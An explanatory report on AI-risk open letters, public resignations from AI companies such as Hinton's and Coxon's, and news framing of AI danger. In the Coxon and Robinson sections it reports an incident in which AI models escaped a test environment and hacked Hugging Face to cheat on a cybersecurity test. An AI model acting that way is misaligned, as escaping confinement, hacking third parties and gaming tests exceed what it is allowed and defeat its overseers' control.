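Other critics focused on Musk. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported that he had founded X.AI on 9 March, less than two weeks before the letter's date. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. The spinellis.gr blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that GPT-4 was thought to be the strongest model at the time, so a halt at that level would mainly restrain OpenAI while its rivals caught up. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company".

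Musk's new company, X.AI, is a good reason to give his signature less weight, although he had been warning about AI since at least 2014. Bengio and Russell, who helped with the letter, had no stake in the company, so it is no reason to discount them. But the press had made Musk the face of the letter, so doubts about him affected how people saw everyone else who signed.

### The extinction statement

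Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, so it was much harder to disagree with only part of it. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other risks to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

In Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said the statement was short because a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies.

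The organisation also wanted to create "common knowledge" of these worries, meaning that people would share them and know that others did too. Suppose a hundred researchers are privately afraid of AI, but each expects colleagues to laugh. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof that nobody else is afraid. A public list of names can end that silence. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private.

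The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed when it was published on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. This guarded against the kind of false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

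Hinton and Bengio both signed, but Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not. The three had shared the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Three heads of leading AI companies also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted that the pause letter had lacked the support of executives from the major companies. The pause would have stopped some of their work. The new statement contained no specific demands, so they could sign it and keep training larger models. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the sentence gave no details about how severe the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do so.

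The one-sentence text made a signature easier to interpret, because nobody could sign it while rejecting almost all of it, as Vardi could with the pause letter. But it didn't specify the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign, because even the smaller figure might justify making the risk a global priority.

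The executives dominated the coverage. *The New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders" in its headline and first sentence, and DW's headline began with "Top AI executives". Meyer (2023) named only one signatory in the headline *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. The organisers contributed to this with a press release that was titled "Top AI Scientists Warn" but listed the three chief executives first among its notable signatories. The statement's own page listed Hinton and Bengio first.

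Because the warning was presented as coming from companies, critics questioned their motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, though he thought most of them meant well. Such suspicions are fair when directed at executives, but they don't explain why academics with no AI company to promote signed the same statement. Hendrycks answered the claim that the warning was a distraction by saying that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to address only those.

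Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, soon shared the statement on Twitter and said the government was looking at it very carefully. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in the European Parliament. The statement was a single sentence, so it was easy to quote, and politicians could endorse it without committing to any particular policy.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

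On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than its earlier demand for a six-month pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

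Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition is conditional, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough. In a field this divided, the conditions might not be met for decades. It is also unclear when training a stronger model would count as developing superintelligence, so companies could keep going while insisting that their latest model falls short.

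The signatories were far more varied than in 2023. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, the actor Stephen Fry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The press release names no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

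This time journalists led with celebrities. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before the Nobel-winning scientist, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) also put celebrities first. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. A prince's signature is relevant to the second condition, public support, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers could control a superintelligent machine. A list that includes both Bannon and Rice suggests that worry about AI crosses party lines, and the institute released a poll with the statement to make the same point.

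More than 700 people had signed at the launch. The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures by that evening and was displaying 134,015 by mid-2026, after checks that included email verification and staff review. Most signatories were members of the public, so the total is better evidence of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

The race continued, and at the United Nations in September 2026 several world leaders called for restraint. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions. In November the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), about the attempt to create AI that can build better AI. Campaigners have also looked for new kinds of famous supporters. Online video creators led Team Human's statement *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls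 for a global slowdown through international agreements. The creators say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4; governments to step in if labs refuse | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority; no specific measures | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
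| **Signatories** | About 1,100 at first, later more than 30,000; Bengio, Russell, Musk, Wozniak | More than 350 at release; Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | More than 700 at launch, 134,015 by mid-2026; Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Prince Harry |
| **Time horizon** | An immediate pause of at least six months | None given | No end date; the press release cites experts who expect superintelligence in under ten years |
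| **What followed** | No pause; wide coverage and a dispute over hype and present harms | Sunak and von der Leyen took it up; critics questioned the executives' motives | No prohibition by December 2026; wide coverage and further campaigns |

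## Resignations from AI companies, from Geoffrey Hinton to Jacob Coxon

People tend to take a warning about AI more seriously when it comes from someone who has just quit an AI company, because resigning can mean giving up a salary, valuable shares and a career, while signing an open letter usually requires no sacrifice. Several such warnings made headlines between May 2023 and October 2026. They are good evidence of what the people who left believed, but often much weaker evidence about the companies.

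### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May 2023 Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton, then 75, had worked there for a decade and had helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He told Metz he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He also worried that fake images and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, and that AI would take jobs.

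Hinton explained his change of mind to *MIT Technology Review* in the same week. For decades he had tried to make neural networks more like the brain, assuming that this would make them better. By early 2023 he suspected that they already had two advantages over it. First, their way of learning might be better. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 seemed to hold hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Second, digital systems can be exact copies of each other, which lets them share what they learn much faster than people, who have to teach each other in words. If 10,000 copies of a network each train on different data, they can pool the changes to their connections so that every copy gains what the others learned.

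One objection to the comparison with the brain is that GPT-4's broader knowledge came from training on far more text than any person could read. The point about copying is harder to dispute because it follows from how digital computers work. Both are reasons to think that AI could overtake people, but whether it would be dangerous is a separate question.

Metz presented Hinton as joining a growing number of critics who thought that companies were racing towards danger. The same day, Hinton objected on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". Metz's reading had some basis, since he also reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year and was now racing to match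 Microsoft's chatbot. But Hinton's complaint was about competition between companies, and many readers thought he had quit in protest at his employer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, still counts him among the "safety-motivated" exits from AI companies, although he also gives Hinton's actual reason.

Hinton also had more ordinary reasons to leave. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire, and that he wanted to say some good things about Google, which would be more credible once he no longer worked there. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He probably gave up little by leaving, so the resignation itself adds little to his credibility. It matters more that a leading expert changed his mind, even though doing so could hurt the reputation of his life's work, and gave reasons that other people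 could examine.

### Why a resignation persuades

A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would demand a lot from someone who did not mean it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. A degree could show ability even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it much harder to earn.

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company to warn about its risks. Leaving costs them $1 million in pay and shares, and the attention brings in $200,000 from speaking fees and job offers. Someone who didn't believe the warning would lose $800,000 by giving it. Someone who did believe it might accept that loss for a clear conscience or a small chance of preventing a disaster. Listeners can therefore infer that a researcher who resigns is probably sincere.

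Resigning is weaker evidence that a researcher's warning is sincere if they have already secured their shares, are about to retire or have a well-paid job waiting at a rival. Fame also weakens this evidence, because it makes resigning more rewarding. Even a resignation that involves a large sacrifice doesn't show that the warning is correct. Insiders may also have seen things that outsiders haven't, which is a separate reason to listen to them, but mainly when they are describing what they saw.

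Even a sincere resignation may say little about a company, because large companies employ many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 5,000 staff. If the company is careful, each of them has a 0.05% chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year. If it is reckless, each has a 0.2% chance. The chance that at least one person resigns is then:

careful company: 1 − 0.9995^5,000 ≈ 92%

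reckless company: 1 − 0.998^5,000 > 99.99%

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is reckless, or odds of 1 to 9. News that someone has resigned is only about 1.09 times as likely at a reckless company as at a careful one, so the odds move to 1.09 to 9, and the probability rises to about 11%. If the outsider had instead picked one employee in advance, that person's resignation would be four times as likely at the reckless company, and the odds would move to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The outsider has to choose beforehand because they could find something special about anyone who left.

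| What the outsider learns about the year | Chance if careful | Chance if reckless | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one employee resigned in alarm | 92% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| An employee named in advance resigned in alarm | 0.05% | 0.2% | 31% |
| Exactly three employees resigned in alarm | 21% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Exactly ten employees resigned in alarm | 0.02% | 13% | 98% |

The last two rows show how much a full count would help. On average, 2.5 people a year would resign in public alarm from a careful company of this size, and ten from a reckless one. Three such resignations in a year would therefore be reassuring, even if each made a worrying headline. These figures assume that people decide independently, but one resignation can encourage another, so ten would be weaker evidence of recklessness than the table suggests.

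It is also hard to know which departures to count. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" and called the decision personal. When OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, left during a 2026 reorganisation, The Next Web described him as one of a "string" of senior safety figures who had left in two years. That string includes both people who quit in protest and people whose teams the company had merged or closed.

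Outsiders also hear much less from employees who stay. Some who stay presumably think that the risk is small or that their employer handles it well, and have no reason to say so publicly. Others are worried but think they can do more good from inside. But Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That letter is better evidence of worry inside the companies than any single resignation.

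### OpenAI's exit agreements and the departures of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman the previous November, said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. But Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

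Leike also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20% OpenAI had promised. Leike's warning was more useful than a general statement of alarm because journalists could check whether the company had kept a specific promise. Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so he had not given up on building advanced AI.

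Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to human-level AI but not ready for it, and that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect". He suspected that other safety researchers had left for similar reasons, but could not speak for all of them.

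His departure also helped to reveal why former employees had said so little. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. At a fast-growing private company this could be most of what a person owned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and later told *The New York Times* that about $1.7 million was at stake.

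Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

The agreements made Kokotajlo's warning strong evidence of his sincerity, because he was prepared to lose a fortune to keep the right to speak. They also made other former employees' silence before May 2024 almost useless as evidence that OpenAI was safe. Those who thought it was safe would have kept quiet, but so would many who thought it was dangerous and needed the money.

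On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who warned that a company was about to release a dangerous but legal model would have little protection.

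The letter's signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They would support a culture of open criticism and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It had far fewer signatures than the large open letters of 2023, but its signatories were describing workplaces they knew.

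### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Two researchers left leading AI companies in the same week of February 2026 for reasons that had little in common, though it was easy to take their departures as more examples of the same alarm about AI.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on 9 February. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that the danger came "from a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. He planned to explore a degree in poetry. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* overstated his title and called the letter cryptic. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), many commentators suggested that compromises on safety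 had driven him out. The letter is good evidence that he was troubled, but it reveals little about Anthropic's safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, explaining why in an essay for *The New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit what it knew about them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and proposed other ways to pay for wide access. Her warning was about present harms, namely privacy and manipulation by a product already on sale, and it would be misleading to count either her or Sharma among the insiders who fear extinction.

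### Jacob Coxon's post of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached more people than any other, though the 27-year-old was almost unknown outside the field. He did research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

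Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he thought AI was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. As evidence of the speed, he pointed to mathematics, where OpenAI had just announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If AI could speed up AI research in the same way, each generation of systems would help build the next one faster.

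Coxon's evidence for the lack of control was an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. He thought this made it plausible that AI systems could escape human control.

The post had more than 90 million views within a day. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that it had more than 150 million within two days. Leike's post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg treats the view count for the most recent post as over 100 million accounts on X, but X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can add several views. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post or agreed with it.

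Politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. That autumn Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on pacing AI development.

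Coxon's argument was not new, and he attributed the reaction to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes an interview in which he cited the recent incidents of AI systems escaping their test environments. These gave him a current example of the loss of control that Hinton had asked people to imagine in 2023. Lichtenberg also thinks that a backlash against data centres, which had become widely unpopular early in 2026, made people more willing to listen. Coxon had also sought press coverage by giving *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. That is weak evidence of vanity, because anyone who sincerely wanted to warn the public would do the same.

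Some people probably reacted because others already had. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views don't make Coxon's claims more credible than Leike's or Sharma's. Polls are a better guide to whether he changed anyone's mind.

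### Evan Hubinger's reply

Much of the story's impact came from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he did not accuse it of a lack of effort. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the warning "vastly more explosive" with his backing.

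Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported. He worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity, though he did not spell out how it could then wipe people out. His figure is a personal judgement about systems that do not exist yet, which matters a great deal for how news organisations report such odds. Although he supported Coxon, he did not endorse Coxon's date of the end of the decade, which was a little over three years away. His own estimate ran to 2036.

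In one respect, Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation. Among thousands of employees, someone was quite likely to quit in alarm. But an outsider wondering whether Anthropic could control a superintelligent system might well have chosen in advance to ask Hubinger, its head of alignment science, and he said the company had no plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, rightly stresses that this was an on-the-record statement from the person responsible for the work. She also calls it unprompted, but he was replying to Coxon. The admission is hard to see as an advertisement, even if talk of dangerous power can sometimes make a product look impressive.

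Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is weaker evidence than his statement about the plan. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, vouches for his sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He points out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, long before language models made anyone rich. This is a good answer to the charge that Hubinger was trying to raise the value of his employer's shares. But it also means that he was worried well before current systems existed, so his view may owe less to what he has seen inside the company than the public assumed. People who fear extinction are also more likely to take jobs in alignment. Hinton changed his mind, which gave outsiders more reason to reconsider than the opinion of someone who had been worried all along.

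Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, also supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but Benton had left about two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. His own explanation, published on 11 September, was less dramatic than Coxon's and more specific about remedies. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check their safety measures.

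### Coxon's short career and missing details

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had spent three years doing research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI", which readers could take to mean three years at each. He spent about three years at the two companies combined. According to Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including its GPT-4o model, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Most of his time at the two companies was therefore at OpenAI, although the headlines were mainly about Anthropic.

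Anthropic's staff had to work there for six months before any of their shares vested. Coxon left two months short of that, giving up equity in a company about to sell shares to the public. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares secured.

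But he still held equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if frightening talk about AI raises the value of AI companies, and lose if it leads to strict regulation. He had also become famous overnight and was considering a career in independent commentary on AI. The lost shares are good evidence that he wasn't trying to profit from Anthropic's flotation, the most obvious suspicion, but they don't rule out other motives.

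In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a "junior researcher" set off such a panic. He complains that journalists barely questioned where the claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Coxon's seniority matters more for some of his claims than for others. Four months is long enough to learn what colleagues think about extinction, especially at Anthropic, where he said people discussed it openly, but it is a short time to judge how well a company manages safety. Training language models gives nobody special knowledge of whether governments could contain a dangerous system, so Coxon's view on that question deserves no more weight than any other thoughtful person's.

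He also overstated how far his colleagues agreed. His most quoted sentence was about "the people building AI" in general, but CTech reports that he wrote in the same thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He told Booth that many more people there were in it just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. By his own account, the belief was common at Anthropic and much less common at OpenAI. Benton and Hubinger both worked on safety at Anthropic, so they can confirm only what he said about Anthropic.

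Other critics objected that Coxon gave no details. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and wanted specific instances of negligence that people could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. In her commentary for Fortune, Forlini also asked for emails, screenshots or an account of a warning that managers had ignored.

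How much this gap matters depends on the claim. Coxon's main argument was a forecast that competition will push companies to build systems they can't control. No leaked email could establish that, and outsiders can judge his evidence for it, such as the Hugging Face incident, as well as he can. But he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that accusation needs examples. He didn't have one for Anthropic. When Axios asked, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would cut corners later, under pressure. That fear is reasonable, but it is a much weaker charge than most readers would have taken from his post.

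Forlini also says that Coxon offered the public no solution. His post did not propose one and mainly urged other researchers to speak up, but he told Booth that leading companies should at least agree not to use their most powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones. Forlini credits him for surrendering his shares and for making it easier for other insiders to come forward, and she rejects the view that he did more harm than good.

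Coxon's account of the people who stayed may be more valuable than his forecast. He told Booth that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues, and that they broadly agreed the industry was taking serious risks. They kept working because they thought the race would continue with or without them, so they might as well make their own part of it as safe as possible. If he is right, the thousands who did not resign aren't necessarily confident in what the industry is doing. But he chose whom to talk to and whom to describe, and people who are thinking of quitting in alarm probably confide in colleagues who share the feeling. An anonymous survey of staff would be much better evidence of what they think.

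### David Robinson leaves OpenAI and Bengio calls for others to follow

David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month after Coxon's post. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October, in which he argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch leaves OpenAI too little room for care. He wanted the rigour people expect at a nuclear power plant. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

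Several of the objections to Coxon do not apply to Robinson, who had been at OpenAI longer than most of its employees and whose job concerned safety directly. He also criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

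The first part of his argument is almost true by definition, since nobody can learn from errors without making some. Software companies have worked this way for decades because they can usually repair the damage. The second part matters more, because if each failure is larger than the last, one may eventually be impossible to repair, and trial and error then stops being sensible. One breach is not enough to establish such a trend, but researchers could test the claim by counting incidents and measuring their severity over time, provided that companies report them.

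OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, who agreed that the company improves but objected that it does so after things go wrong. A better answer would be an example of OpenAI delaying a launch because of a problem found beforehand. The News International provided some evidence of restraint at the time when it reported Robinson's departure "as OpenAI pauses training".

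On 8 October Bengio (2026), in an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, told people who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had played down the risks for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He had read Coxon's description of colleagues who kept their heads down, and wanted them to see that they had a choice. He thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company or country must win the race because its rivals would be worse.

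Bengio said that he was not judging people who stayed, and granted that they had far more information and resources than the public. This is the best reason not to follow his advice. If the most worried researchers all left, the companies would lose the people likeliest to notice a danger and argue for a delay. The public would also lose insiders like Hubinger, whose job put him in a position to say that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. But worried staff had worked inside the companies for years without stopping the race, and Benton's move to METR shows that safety researchers can do useful work elsewhere. Bengio also had an interest in recruiting people who left. He runs LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build safer AI, and he told his readers that it lacked time and "people like you".

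His appeal also changes how outsiders should interpret later resignations. Before October 2026, safety researchers who quit publicly had usually decided to do so alone or with a few colleagues. Now that a Turing Award winner has asked the whole profession to quit, a researcher may resign because of his appeal, without having seen anything new at work.

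## How news organisations select and frame stories about AI danger

Many people heard about the extinction statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation from the news. Journalists had decided to cover these events, chosen whom to quote and picked a few words for the headline. Some researchers who study such choices find coverage of AI too kind to the industry, while others find it too frightening. Both can be right, partly because many of the frightening claims also come from the industry.

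### Whom journalists quote

The research that Rasmus Nielsen reviewed in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mostly contradicts a complaint he had heard in private from many computer scientists, that reporters were obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen was then director of the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen led a study there of British coverage, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies, most of which had found "largely positive evaluations" of AI and a focus on economics.

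Companies make this kind of reporting easy because a product launch gives a journalist a date, a spokesperson and something to show. Sceptical academics seldom have anything to announce. But a story that starts from a product launch can still be critical, so Brennen's 60% measures where stories came from, not whether they were favourable. Nielsen's main complaint is that journalists often take claims about what AI can do, or might one day do, at face value.

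Journalists can also rely too heavily on the AI industry for warnings. Many headlines about the extinction statement began with the executives who had signed it, and the most quoted estimate of extinction risk in 2026 came from an Anthropic employee. A reporter who repeats a company researcher's forecast that AI will kill everyone is relying on the industry to predict the effects of its own technology, just like a reporter who repeats a company's forecast that AI will cure diseases.

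People in the industry may also speak differently to reporters than to each other. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, interviews with executives make the industry look calmer than it is. Coxon is the only source for these private conversations, though Evan Hubinger's public reply to him is consistent with the claim.

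### What makes a warning news

Journalists have a respectable reason to prefer bad news, because exposing a dangerous product may protect people from it, while praising a good one mainly helps to sell it. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, argued that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". He was speaking to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

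Bad news also attracts readers. In mid-2023 Steve Rose of *The Guardian* tweeted that the newspaper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had had five times as many readers as its article on the best cases. An essay by the investor Ian Hogarth about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times*' website on the day it appeared. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, called Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of *The New York Times*. Weiss-Blatt picked these few successful articles to make her point, so they don't establish how many readers alarming stories attract on average. But editors see such numbers every day and have good reason to commission more stories like these.

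Some journalists think AI is an especially easy subject to frighten people with. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed out that people had grown up with films in which AI takes over the world. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology, blamed competition between news organisations. A shallow or sensational story costs less to produce than a careful one and often gets more attention. He thinks the best technology journalism mostly reaches people who already know the subject.

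### Which dangers the press covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which AI harms journalists write about. The researchers downloaded 31,252 English-language online articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024, from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described a harm, summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that the model's sorting closely matched their own.

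The model found at least one harm in 12,385 articles, about 40% of the total. Among these articles, a single category covering inequality, lost jobs and environmental damage was a leading concern, appearing in 44.6% of South African articles and 37.3% of American ones but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share mentioning deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

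Allaham and colleagues put extinction and loss of control in the same category as ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that mentioned harm, so warnings about machines escaping control must have appeared in fewer. In these outlets and years, existential risk does not seem to have displaced coverage of present harms, at least by number of articles. But the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone read.

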